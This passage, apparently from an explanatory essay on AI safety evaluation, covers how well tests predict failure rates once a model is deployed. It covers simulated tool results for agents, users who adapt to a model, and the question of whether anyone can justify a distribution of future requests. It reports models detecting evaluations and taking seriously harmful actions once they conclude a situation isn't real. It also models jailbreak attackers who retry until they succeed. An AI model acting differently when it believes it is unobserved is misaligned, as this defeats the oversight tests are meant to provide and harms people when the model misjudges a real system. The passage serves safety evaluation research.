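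Better imitations may not solve that. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. Many of the most serious risks concern tasks that nobody yet gives to a model. These tasks have no usage share to weight by, and any test of them will look odd.

### Simulating the tools that agents use

An *agent* reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, and the results affect its next step. A developer usually cannot restore all of those files and services to their state at the time of a past request. An unreleased model tested on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

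Williams and colleagues have a second language model invent what each tool would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's programming agent. To measure realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 judge the same session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four aids:

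- the original session, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including errors such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the judge's instructions alongside the simulator's over eight rounds, so the judge was not especially easy to fool.

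Still, a judge that guessed on 99% of the pairs and always spotted the fake in the other 1% would also produce the 49.5% figure. If an agent does serious damage in one session in 10,000, all of those sessions could be in that 1%. Access to the original session also helps least when the new model takes a different path from the old one, which is when a test of the new model is most needed. Comparing the simulation's failure rates with known ones is a more direct check. When the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions, they got rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

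An agent that believes it is in a simulation may also act carelessly. Anthropic now measures how often its models take seriously harmful actions after concluding that the situation isn't real, and found this significantly less often in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5. When the model is right, the test overstates the danger in real use, but if a model mistakes a real system for a simulation, its harmful actions do real damage.

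### Users who respond to the model

People decide what to send partly on the basis of what the model does. They rephrase requests that it refuses and bring harder tasks to a more capable model. They also share attacks that work, such as the jailbreak prompts that WildChat's users had copied from the internet. The usage shares therefore depend on the model, and the failure rate in traffic becomes

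$$R(m) = \sum_h W_h(m)\,q_h(m).$$

A developer who weights a new model's results by last month's usage is combining the new $q_h$ with the old $W_h$.

Suppose the chatbot in the running example receives a million requests a week, of which 2,000 are hazardous. The new model fails on 10% of hazardous requests, half the old rate, and is otherwise unchanged. Attackers respond by making twice as many attempts.

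| | Hazardous requests | Failure rate | Hazardous failures | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 0.74% |
| New model, forecast | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 0.72% |
| New model, actual | 4,000 | 10% | 400 | 0.74% |

The developer predicted the failure rate per prompt perfectly, but the number of dangerous replies is twice the forecast because users made twice as many attempts as expected. More generally, multiplying the failure rate by $r$ and the number of attempts by $a$ multiplies the number of failures by $ar$.

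One would expect this doubling if attackers never gave up. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, which is five for the old model and ten for the new one. Every attacker eventually succeeds, so the safer model delays attackers but stops none of them. If attackers stop after ten attempts, 89% of them succeed against the old model and 65% against the new one. In that case, halving the failure rate per prompt reduces the number of successful attackers by about a quarter.

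Real attackers could do better or worse than this. A shared jailbreak might work for everyone on the first attempt, but a company can ban an account after repeated violations. Some people will give up or switch to a competitor's model, and the old usage shares would then overstate the danger.

Deployment simulation replaces only the last reply in a conversation, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the new one. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That is reassuring about common failures in ordinary conversations, but it is weak evidence about determined attackers, who may start a new conversation for each attempt. A developer could learn more by first releasing the model to a random sample of users and comparing their traffic with everyone else's, although attacks that spread between the two groups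 would make the comparison less accurate.

### Can anyone justify a distribution of future requests?

Mukundan and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection in a paper on AI in consequential services such as hiring and healthcare, where they want institutions to justify each claim they rely on. They accept that one can define a probability distribution over everything users might type, but argue that this doesn't show future requests will follow it. What users type depends on their own choices, the model's replies, the interface design and the surrounding workflow, and past conversations alone cannot identify the process that will produce the next ones.

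On this view, a claim that a model fails on 0.74% of requests needs a substantive argument for why the tested requests represent future use. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that without one, a benchmark average can't defensibly be interpreted as a guarantee. They accept that it may be possible to justify a distribution of requests for a bounded workflow. A tool that summarises letters for one hospital department might qualify, but a distribution would be much harder to justify for a chatbot that anyone can use for anything. For open-ended uses, they recommend making narrower claims based on scenario tests and stating which tasks, populations, languages, tools and model versions those claims cover.

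Mukundan and colleagues ask for empirical evidence of the link between test and deployment. Williams and colleagues' proposal to score evaluations as forecasts after release suggests a way to provide it. If a developer's forecasts have usually been within a factor of two, that record is evidence of the link, even without a complete theory of where requests come from. A weather service earns trust in its rain probabilities the same way, by being right about as often as it said it would be.

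The reply seems right for common failures and similar releases, but a track record is weak evidence about a release unlike the earlier ones. Williams and colleagues' check of GPT-5.4 also covered only days seven to 21 after release, so it would have missed an attack that took a month to spread. For a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, a developer cannot build a track record without letting the catastrophe happen.
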